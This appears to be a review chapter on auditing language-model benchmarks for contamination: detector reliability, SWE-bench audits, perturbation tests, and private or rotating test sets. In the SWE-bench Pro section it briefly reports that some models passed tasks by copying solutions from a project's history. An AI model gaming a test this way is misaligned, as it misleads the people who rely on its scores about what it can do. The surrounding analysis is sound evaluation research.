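An auditor of a benchmark faces a harder question, because developers may legitimately train on the practice questions that come with it. After Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions that the model had not seen. They say a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, since closely related data can have the same effect. Very varied datasets can also score near 50% without any leak. CoDeC is therefore most useful for comparing many models on one dataset and looking for outliers.

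*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added a control. Four small models had CoDeC scores between 21% and 78% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The researchers then redefined the arithmetic operators in the same problems and recalculated the solutions, producing text that no model could have seen. Every model scored 0% on the new text, and the researchers concluded that the models had memorised the original. The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because an example showing how a redefined operator works probably makes the next solution much easier to predict, whatever the model has memorised.

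Opoku and Banahene recommend a 2024 test based on question order for auditors who want a positive finding. A model trained on the benchmark file should assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. If the model did not train on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking above each of 99 random shuffles. The test should fail to detect training on questions that entered the data one at a time, because the data would not contain their order.

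### How often the detectors are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three detectors on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of the detectors' 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

One of the detectors was CoDeC. Another, LLM Dataset Inference, combines many membership scores, which estimate whether a text was in the training data, and tests whether the suspect questions score higher than a comparison set the model was not trained on. When no such set exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a text generator on the suspect data and uses its output instead.

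LLM Dataset Inference works only if the two sets of questions it compares differ solely in whether the model was trained on them. The study checked this with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had trained it on GSM8K's training questions, but not on GSM8K's test questions or on the training or test questions of MMLU or DROP, a reading benchmark. At all three model sizes, the detector flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks, correctly for GSM8K but wrongly for MMLU and DROP. The false positives probably occurred because a benchmark's training and test questions differ slightly in difficulty or style, which is called distribution shift, and the detector registered that difference as exposure.

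| Method | Correct verdicts on OLMo 2, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference (could not run in 3 cases) | 13 |
| CoDeC | 9 |
| Always answering "not in the training data" | 15 |

The study does not report the last row, but the row follows from its design, since only three of the 18 cases were real exposure. None of the detectors beat an auditor who never suspects exposure.

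Benchmarks are also small, and few have enough text to train a good generator for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. When the generator was trained on only 2,000 samples per dataset, its text was easy to tell from the real text, and the detector got 12 of 32 verdicts right. Training the generator on nearly all of the data raised that to 23. On posts from the website Hacker News, the extra training data changed all eight verdicts from wrong to right. GSM8K's test set was too small to run the method at all.

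The detectors were no more reliable on specialised models. LLM Dataset Inference missed the training questions from the medical benchmark MedQA in every medical model. The study used default settings throughout, so carefully tuned detectors might do better than 60%.

Some newer methods offer a statistical guarantee. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several detectors to filter leaked questions out of a benchmark. The user sets a limit on the false discovery rate, here the expected share of leaked questions among those the filter keeps. If the limit is 10% and the filter keeps 300 questions, at most about 30 of them should be leaked on average.

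The guarantee does not show which of the kept questions are leaked. The score on them may also differ from the score on a clean benchmark, because the removed questions may have been easier or harder than the rest. The filter also needs a detector score for each question, and Opoku and Banahene point out that someone who gets only answers from a closed model cannot obtain these scores. Chai, Zhe and Sakuma (2026) add in *When Benchmarks Leak* that removing questions becomes unreliable once contamination is moderate or severe.

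An auditor who plans to accuse a developer needs a limit on false accusations instead. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* limits the expected share of mistakes among the texts it identifies as training data. It calibrates its detector on data the model is known not to have seen, so it probably has the same weakness as LLM Dataset Inference if that data differs from the suspect questions.

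### Later training can hide a leak or undo it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked half the questions of six benchmarks into the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, together with solutions from a stronger model. The model's average accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% when it was trained without the leak. They then continued training on only clean questions, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

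Before the reinforcement learning, a detector based on average log-probability ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one about 75% of the time. Afterwards the figure was 61%, and with more training steps it approached the 50% expected from guessing. The contaminated model's accuracy was still 45.6%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but their baseline is a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. A clean model with the same reinforcement learning scored 40.5%, so 5.0 points is the fairer figure. By either measure, most of the inflation remained even though the leak had become harder to detect.

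The cause seems to be clipping, a standard feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities. The detector lost 14.2 points with clipping and 2.2 without it. A developer who trains with clipping could therefore hide a leak unintentionally.

Wang and colleagues also gave finished reasoning models a last round of training on leaked questions with worked solutions. Almost all of the ten detectors they tried did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on the unleaked half of each benchmark, so that half was no longer a clean comparison.

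In other experiments, further training removed most or all of the inflation itself. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on test questions repeated up to 144 times. The model had no measurable advantage on those questions after further clean training on about five times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. With OLMo-7B, a larger model, four repetitions raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

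*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found substantial forgetting, but questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after the same amount of further training. Further training therefore may not erase the effect of a leak, and if the leak happens near the end of training, there is little time for forgetting.

These results make a negative finding hard to interpret. The detector may find nothing because the model has forgotten the questions, in which case the score is roughly fair, or because reinforcement learning has hidden a leak that still inflates the score.

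### Working from answers alone

A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can search for it and leave those files out of their training data. An auditor can give a model the first part of the string and ask for the rest. If the missing part is eight random hexadecimal digits, a model that never saw it has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of guessing it.

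This assumes that the string stays with the questions. But someone may copy the questions to a forum without the string, and a program that rewords questions, like the one behind QA-base, won't necessarily keep it. A model may also have learned the string from a page that quotes it without any questions. Opoku and Banahene mention a stronger design called DyePack, which plants randomised markers in a benchmark, but the markers have to be added before release.

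For an existing benchmark, the auditor can write a held-out twin (sometimes called a retro-holdout), a new set of questions as similar as possible to the old ones, and compare scores. The rebuilt ImageNet test, an early example, shows the method's main weakness, because most of the drop in scores turned out not to be overfitting. GSM1k, from 2024, is a held-out twin of GSM8K. According to Opoku and Banahene, accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families and barely changed for others. As with the two halves of MCP-Atlas, the difference between families is more informative than the size of any one drop.

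Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but comparing scores on the two wordings misses most of the effect of a leak. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the public wording of 100 questions. The models gained 25 points on that wording and 19 points on paraphrases that were not in the training data, so an auditor who compared the two would see a gap of only 6 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

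On HellaSwag, even models with no known exposure lost about 21 points from the paraphrasing alone. *CleanScore* therefore includes a control, a set of unpublished questions reworded in the same way. Suppose the gap between the original and reworded scores is between 2 and 10 points on the benchmark and between −1 and 3 on the control. The auditor also allows 2 points in either direction for differences between the two sets of questions. The advantage from exposure is then between 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 points and 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 points, so the auditor can't rule out zero.

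Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and found no sign that the models scored higher on the public wording. But their rule for declaring contamination detects a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits, so this is weak evidence that the models are uncontaminated.

### An audit of six models

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) combines three methods to audit GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B on MMLU. It concludes that contamination is pervasive, but the evidence is much weaker than that conclusion requires.

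The first experiment searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. It counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word runs and the exact text of its answer. The rate was 13.8% overall and 66.7% in philosophy. The philosophy figure is six questions out of nine, which is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 93%. A question can also be on the web without being in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 rather than measuring it.

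In the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions from six subjects. In one version it replaced names with descriptions, and average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. A description adds a step of reasoning, so some drop is likely without any leak, and the experiment had no unseen questions for measuring that drop. On the plainer paraphrases, GPT-4o's own score rose by 8.9 points. Reddy M and Karmakar say the largest drops, in law and ethics, match the contamination rates from the first experiment. But none of the six subjects is among the 15 most contaminated that they list, and the match relies on rates for related subjects, such as accounting's rate for law.

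The third experiment hid a wrong answer option or a word from the question and asked the model to restore it. On average, 72.5% of questions counted as memorised. The assumed rate of lucky guesses for a missing word was nearly zero, but many words are easy to guess from context. For example, anyone who knows some biology can complete "the mitochondrion is the site of cellular ...".

DeepSeek-R1's results seem more likely to come from a problem with how Reddy M and Karmakar collected or scored its answers than from what they call "distributed memorization". The model got 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, although DeepSeek reports about 91% on MMLU. It also never restored a missing word, while the other models did so at least half the time.

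The first experiment shows that many MMLU questions are easy to find online. Repeating the other two experiments on questions written after the models' release would show how much of the effect comes from memorization.

### What an auditor can say

An auditor can establish that the training data contained test questions by searching it and finding whole questions with their answers. It is nearly as good evidence if the model writes out complete questions that the auditor hasn't shown it, provided they can't be worked out from the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* finds matches for 13% to 14% of WinoGrande in all four of its models but discounts them because that benchmark's questions come in near-identical pairs.

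A high CoDeC or membership score suggests that the model is unusually familiar with this kind of material. This is reason to ask the developer for the training data, but not enough to accuse them of training on the test. To estimate how many points a leak added, the auditor needs a comparison, such as a well-matched twin or a model trained the same way without the leak.

After a negative finding, the auditor should say what the method looked for and what it would have missed. "We searched all the training data and found no shared run of 13 words" is useful, but it doesn't rule out translations or paraphrases. "The public wording gives an advantage of at most 5 points" is also useful, but a much larger leak could still have raised scores on both wordings. None of these methods can show that the model is uncontaminated. The auditor can make a negative finding more informative by planting a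 leak in a similar model, giving that model the same later training, and reporting how often the method detects the leak.

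## What does adversarial prompting show that an ordinary test run does not?

An ordinary test run gives the model each question once, in one wording, and counts the correct answers. Adversarial prompting can show that a model has memorised test material, or that its score depends on details that shouldn't matter. An elicitation audit prompts the model in many ways to see whether it can reproduce the test. A perturbation audit rewords or alters the questions and checks whether the score drops.

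Prompting a model to recite a benchmark problem and testing it on altered versions can lead to different conclusions about overfitting. A model may recite a problem word for word and still solve a reworded version, and a model that has never seen a question may fail it once someone adds typos. Both audits need only the model's answers, so outsiders can run them on closed models, where most statistical contamination tests don't work.

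### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a code change, called a patch. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version for unfair ones. It became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

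OpenAI first reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks (about 82) had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task could be passed only with a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The 59.4% figure is a poor estimate for the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI picked these 138 for being hard to pass. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark.

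Flawed tasks help detect when a model is relying on memory, because a model that passes one may be using information that the task description doesn't contain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, a web framework, had probably added this parameter around version 4.1. This information about Django's history didn't necessarily come from the benchmark, but it still inflates the score because it wouldn't help with a new bug in an unfamiliar project.

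OpenAI then ran an elicitation audit on GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using GPT-5 to do the questioning.

1. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the reference patch and the tests, so it had the full answer to compare replies with.
2. GPT-5 questioned the target model over 15 turns. It could change the background instructions, the user's message, and the opening words of the target's own reply, which the target then had to continue.
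3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the reply contained and labelled the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. GPT-5 adapted its next attempt to the earlier replies.
5. For each "strong" result, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
6. OpenAI staff reviewed the "strong" examples that they published.

The check for leaked hints matters because GPT-5 has the answer and its task is to get the target model to repeat it. In the published GPT-5.2 example, the hint was that the code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and proposed returning early if the username or the password is missing. A programmer could work out the username check from the hint, so the evidence of memory is the class, the method and the password check.

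The Claude example is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude reproduced a code comment and the lines beneath it almost perfectly, but the reference patch deletes those lines, so they were already in the project's code before the fix. A model trained only on the old code could have reproduced them. The prompt had also described what the fix did. The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt contained only the benchmark's name and the task's ID, yet Gemini returned the substance of the description and the exact change to the code.

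OpenAI published one example per model and did not say how many tasks earned a "strong" label. The audit is therefore good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't estimate how many points exposure added to the models' scores. OpenAI also reported no run on tasks the models could not have seen, which would show how often the procedure produces a "strong" label by accident. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no complete patch. But Pro's tasks are longer, so complete patches are probably harder to reproduce even for a model that has seen them.

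### Why failure to recite doesn't clear a model

A model can benefit from test material that it cannot recite. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, point out that comparing a model's patch with the reference patch can mislead, because the model may have worked out a similar patch from the bug report, or memorised the idea of the fix and expressed it in different code. *SWE Atlas* (2026) made this comparison on its own coding tasks. For each successful solution, it divided the number of added lines shared with the reference by the number of distinct added lines across both. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. These scores make word-for-word copying unlikely, but *SWE Atlas* acknowledges that they don't rule out contamination.

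Developers may also have trained a model not to reproduce long passages, which would stop it from reciting text it has still memorized. An auditor who extracts nothing in 15 turns hasn't ruled out that other prompts would work.

Partial recall is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models named the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on files from outside the benchmark. Much of the apparent memory was therefore probably good guessing.

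Wu and colleagues check whether a model has seen a fix without asking for the fix. They first test whether the model trained on the project. They pick out snippets that recur within the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context, give the model the beginning of each, and count exact completions. If a model completes 10% of such snippets from projects it has never seen, it would complete 12 or more out of 50 by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. They then check whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, the model has probably seen the fix.

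On three open models with known training data, Wu and colleagues ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about 90% of the time. They then removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the ten leading submissions lost more than 20% of their original score on tasks estimated to take one to four hours. The loss shrank from 40% for 2023 submissions to 5% for 2025 ones. Memorization may not explain all of the loss. The remaining tasks include fixes that developers later removed or rewrote, and those tasks may be harder.

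### SWE-bench Pro and the second retreat

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro. When Scale Labs introduced that benchmark, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later the best pass rate was 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could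 be higher.

Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Some prompts were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the prompt asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it and did not name a replacement.

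The July audit examined task quality and did not test models for memorization, but its figures give a reason to do so. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was weak tests, which make a task easier. That leaves about 25% that should be harder than they appear. A model that failed all of those could score at most about 75%, but the best score was 80.3%, so the top-scoring model must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered broken. Perhaps "broken" often means difficult rather than impossible, or perhaps the model had outside information. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro in June because some models copied solutions from a project's history.

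Developers now add warnings to their own scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to the Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5. For its Opus 4.7 release, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench and, according to *SWE Atlas*, left the flagged problems out of its headline numbers. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders cannot recompute a model's score without the flawed tasks.

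### Four ways to alter a question

Perturbation audits usually reword a question, change its numbers, reorder its answer options or add noise. Each change removes a different shortcut but can also make the question harder for a model that has never seen it.

Changing the numbers in a problem gives the clearest evidence about memorisation. *Beyond Compression* (2026) points out that new numbers change the correct answer, so a memorised answer no longer helps, although a memorised method still does. *VeRA* (2026) gave 16 models new versions of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Average accuracy on the 2024 problems fell by 14.2 points. To check whether the new numbers had made the problems harder, the researchers put a comparably difficult but less widely circulated set, Beyond-AIME, through the same process. The drop on AIME exceeded the drop on Beyond-AIME by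 13.2 points, with a 95% interval from 9.9 to 16.4, and every model showed this excess. Familiarity with the original problems is the most likely explanation.

Rewording changes how a question is asked but keeps the answer the same. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) produced about 20 rewordings per problem and tested eight open models. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording of 500 GSM8K maths problems. Its score falls to 38.2% if a problem counts only when Phi-4 gets the original and every rewording right, and rises to 99.2% if getting any one version right is enough.

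A strict rule applied 20 times magnifies small failure rates, so the 38.2% is less alarming than it sounds. If Phi-4 had an independent 4.4% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings, it would end up at about 38%. Mistakes in the rewordings would have the same effect. One AI model wrote them, another checked that the answer hadn't changed, and a third marked the replies. When Thakur and colleagues used different models in these roles, the average share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. They did not compare any of this with human judgement.

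In an example from Thakur and colleagues, Phi-4 failed a reworded problem about four books on a shelf, replying that there was not enough information. The part of the rewording that they print is a string of questions without any of the books' measurements. If the full version also lacked them, its answer was correct.

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question catches a model that has memorised "C" instead of the answer itself, but it can also change a model's answers for other reasons. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how consistently four models answered after various changes to the prompts. Consistency was 0.913 after paraphrasing and 0.407 after reordering. The effect of reordering was especially strong on questionnaires about political opinions and values, which have no correct answer to memorise. A drop in a model's benchmark score after reordering is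 therefore weak evidence of contamination.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added noise, such as typos and extra spaces, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. A single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, although models with close scores can swap places by chance. Altered prompts can also affect how often a model abstains, which matters for benchmarks that score confidence.

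Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test that includes several versions of each question. The variance is all between questions if the model gets the same 80% of questions right in every version, and all between versions if it gets each question right in 80% of its versions. In the Brittlebench experiments, differences between versions of the same question made up as much as half of the total variance for some models. That is an upper limit on the effect of the changes, because each prompt ran only once and some answers would have varied even if the prompt had stayed the same.

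These altered questions are more trustworthy than most. An AI judge checked a sample of 100 questions for each combination of benchmark and change, and three people labelled samples of the riskiest changes. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it.

### When noise improves the score

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for questions that become easier when damaged. One copy of a model, the router, passes a question to another copy, the worker, which never sees the original. In the clean condition, a single router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy condition, one to nine routers each delete parts of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions together.

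Song and colleagues say that noise should not help a model that is really working out the answers. If it does, they think the fragments have probably triggered recall of the test. They tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 10 of them scored higher with eight noisy routers than in the clean condition.

This is weak evidence of contamination because the comparison changes the number of versions as well as the noise. The noisy worker gets up to nine versions of the question, while the clean worker gets one. A detail that one router drops may survive in another's version, so nine noisy versions together can contain more of the question than one clean but imperfect summary. A fair test would compare nine noisy routers with nine clean ones and also report the score when the worker sees the original question.

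The gains are also small for a 100-question test, and Song and colleagues count even one extra correct answer as a gain. With eight routers, only two of the ten gains pass a standard sign test, which compares how many answers changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong. For Llama-3.3-70B, 17 answers became right and 4 became wrong, and for Qwen3.5-122B, 29 became right and 14 became wrong.

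Qwen3.5-122B scored exactly zero at every setting from three to seven routers, which would almost never happen even by guessing, so the scoring program probably failed to read its answers. Qwen3.5-35B also scored zero at three settings, and its clean score of 16%, from which the experiment's largest gain of 26 points is measured, is suspiciously low. Running the same procedure on newly written questions would settle much of this, because if noise helps there too, the cause is not memory of the test.

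### An audit of an audit

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the mistakes in their own perturbation audit. They tested two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks. Their main measure was the average change in score after edits meant to reverse or alter what a question tests, divided by the average change after edits that shouldn't matter. A high ratio was supposed to show that scores on the benchmark depend more on meaning than on surface form.

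They found five kinds of failure, all of which could produce believable numbers.

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the model | A change to the option labels had no effect on the prompts used for scoring in two benchmarks, so the models looked perfectly stable. |
| The program can't read the answers | It understood only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong. |
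| The scorer measures the wrong thing | Mistral's 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, looked like fairness but meant that it nearly always preferred the stereotype. |
| The error bars ignore pairing | The analysis resampled original and edited questions separately, although they were versions of the same items. |
| The ratio doesn't suit the benchmark | On BBQ, another bias test, a fair model should not react to a change of demographic group, but the ratio treats no reaction as a failure. |

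One scoring fault appeared only when Li and colleagues fixed another bug. The new code used the 50 most likely next tokens, but on ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, those usually included neither possible answer. The program defaulted to the same answer each time this happened, so edits that shouldn't matter seemed to have zero effect. After all the repairs, seven of the ten verdicts changed.

Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone relies on it:

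1. The edits reach the prompt that is actually scored, with fewer than 20% having no effect, and the program can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's original score is clearly better than guessing.
3. Edits that shouldn't matter change the score by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, since otherwise the ratio divides by almost nothing.
4. The error bars keep each original question together with its edited versions.
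5. The auditor states whether the benchmark expects the score to change or to stay the same.
6. After every repair, the auditor inspects the scorer's output and adds a test that would have caught the bug.

None of the ten results could have passed all six checks, because the last two were only proposals and the rules required every check to be in place. We therefore can't conclude from this whether the benchmarks are valid. The evidence also comes from one team's code and two small models, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are.

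The checks have gaps. The third would exclude a model that irrelevant edits barely affect, which is the ideal result. The two TruthfulQA results passed every check in operation, yet after the edits meant to reverse the meaning, the models got every question wrong that they had previously got right, and vice versa. It is hard to believe that models that got about half of the original questions wrong then got all of those right. The same pattern would appear if the models' answers had stayed the same and only the answer key had been reversed.

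Better controls would catch most of these faults. An auditor can save the exact text that reaches the model and compare it with the original to find edits that left the text unchanged. Scoring unaltered questions twice shows how much results vary without any edit. Giving the scorer known right and wrong answers would expose a reversed answer key or a format it can't read. To find out whether a drop in score comes from memorization, the auditor also needs the same controls as for other contamination tests: unseen questions given the same edits, as in *VeRA*, and a model deliberately trained on test questions.

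Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of every bug, including the wrong number it produced and how much the result changed after the fix. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a larger audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checks every benchmark for 15 kinds of failure and records whether each one occurred, even when nobody can measure its effect on the score. The same rule would be useful for a bug log.

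## Do secret or regularly replaced questions keep scores honest?

Hiding or replacing questions prevents memorised answers from raising a score, but only until the questions reach a model's training data. Either method does little to stop developers training for the question type, and makes mistakes in the questions much harder for outsiders to find.

### Five designs

| Design | What it prevents | Main cost | What remains open |
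|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private set | Memorising the questions | Outsiders must trust the organiser | Leaks during testing, undetected errors, gradual overfitting through repeated scores |
| Public and private split | Memorising the private half | The organiser needs enough questions for two tests | The private half has the same weaknesses as a fully private set |
| Questions newer than the model's training cutoff | Memorising from earlier data | The organiser must keep finding new questions | Scores from different months may not be comparable |
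| Questions generated from templates | Memorising particular answers | Someone must write and check the generator | A model can learn the template |
| Questions used once and retired | Memorising, and overfitting through repeated scores | Every round needs a new test | Later models cannot take the same test |

All five leave the question format and the grader unchanged, so a developer can still train for the format or exploit the grader.

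Truong, Wang and colleagues give an example in favour of dated questions in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. Even with only ten problems in each group, luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

A question's recent date protects a score only if the question is new and not a reworked old one. The developer must also have stated the model's training cutoff correctly, including for any later rounds of training, and the model must not be able to search the web during the test.

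Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If March's questions are more difficult than February's, a better model tested in March can score lower than a worse one tested in February. The organiser can rerun older models on each new set, but this costs money and becomes impossible when a developer withdraws a model. Keeping some questions in every set also makes scores comparable, but those questions become as exposed as any that are never replaced.

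Epoch AI, a research group that runs several benchmarks, avoids leaked answers by using open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of them. As of October 29, 2026, every model Epoch had tested had a published knowledge cutoff before the first solution, so none could have memorised one in training. Epoch gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. Few benchmarks can copy this, because most need questions with known answers, and weaker models would probably all score zero on unsolved ones.

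Templates produce new versions of a question by changing its numbers or other details. Truong and colleagues consider this especially useful for testing commercial models, because a developer that records one version does not learn the next. But a developer that records enough versions could work out the template and train on thousands of questions made from it. The method also suits arithmetic better than subjects such as legal advice, because a program has to calculate the correct answer to each new version.

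Using each question only once protects best against memorising, provided the model was finished before anyone wrote the questions. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a system built on this idea but acknowledge that good tests are hard to come up with. A version that needs fewer new questions retires only a fixed share of the question set in each round.

### How testing a model can leak the test

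To test a closed commercial model, an organiser usually has to send every question to the developer's servers. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admissions test. A student remembers little of the exam, but a server can record every question. The questions may then enter the training data by accident, for example if the developer trains on users' conversations.

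The organiser doesn't send the answers, but the developer can get them from an expert or a stronger model. Test traffic may also be easy to recognise, since it often consists of hundreds of similar questions from one account. If another company's AI model marks the responses, the organiser may send that company both the questions and the answer key.

A fully private test set is therefore most trustworthy the first time it is used to test a developer's models. Truong and colleagues report that Scale AI, which sells training data and runs the private SEAL leaderboards, blocks models that may have been exposed to the prompts in earlier testing.

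Under a no-retention agreement, the developer promises to delete the questions after its model has answered them and not to train on them. This is easy to arrange and should prevent most accidental leaks. But the organiser can't check whether the developer has deleted the questions, so it has to rely on the developer's honesty and the penalty for breaking the agreement.

Canary strings can reveal some leaks after they happen. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, attach one to every private item in their benchmark, which tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently depending on their names. They screen submitted results for the string, including slightly altered copies. None of 528 control texts triggered a false alarm.

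The screen would probably miss real leaks, so its low false-alarm rate is not much use. Morla and colleagues call it "a tripwire, not a contamination test". A stored answer contains only a decision, a score and sometimes a request for more information, so a model that had memorised the string would have almost nowhere to write it. The string is also in the benchmark's public code repository, so a model could have learned it there without seeing any private items.

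A more informative canary would be an unpublished string, different for each developer tested. If a later model could complete one of these strings, that would show that the text had leaked, probably from the servers of the developer given that string. This method would still not catch a developer who removed the string before training.

The organiser can run the model on its own computers so that it doesn't have to send out the questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this for face recognition, where companies submit their algorithms and NIST tests them on secret images. This also works for AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public. Morla and colleagues ran one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, on their own machine. But companies with closed models are usually unwilling to hand over the weights.

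Secure computing could protect both the questions and the weights. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test in an enclave could work as follows:

1. The organiser and the developer inspect the program that will run the test.
2. The hardware issues a signed statement identifying the program that it has loaded.
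3. Both sides check the statement, then send the questions and the weights in encrypted form.
4. The program releases only what they agreed on, such as the total score.

If an AI judge marks the answers, it must also run inside the enclave. The method takes considerable engineering, and both sides must trust the hardware, even though researchers have broken into some earlier enclaves.

Wohnig and colleagues call for a sealed testing environment, but in their workflow, testers still send questions to the model provider's servers. Their protection comes from using each question in only one round. A dishonest provider could still get help from a person or a stronger model during the round.

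### Private benchmarks in the saturation study

The most direct comparison of public and private benchmarks is the ICML 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, which covered 56 public benchmarks and four private ones. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by luck. Calling the result R, they defined

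saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models have the same score and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. On LiveBench, a public benchmark with regularly updated questions, the top five models were within 1.09 points of each other and the estimated standard error was 10.3 points, so R was 0.106 and the index was 0.99.

Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference between the public and private groups, so they advise benchmark creators not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence against saturation.

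Four private benchmarks are too few to show that the two groups are alike. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true share among all private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also didn't measure how quickly benchmarks saturate, although its hypothesis was that public ones saturate faster. It compared how tightly the top scores were bunched at a single point in time.

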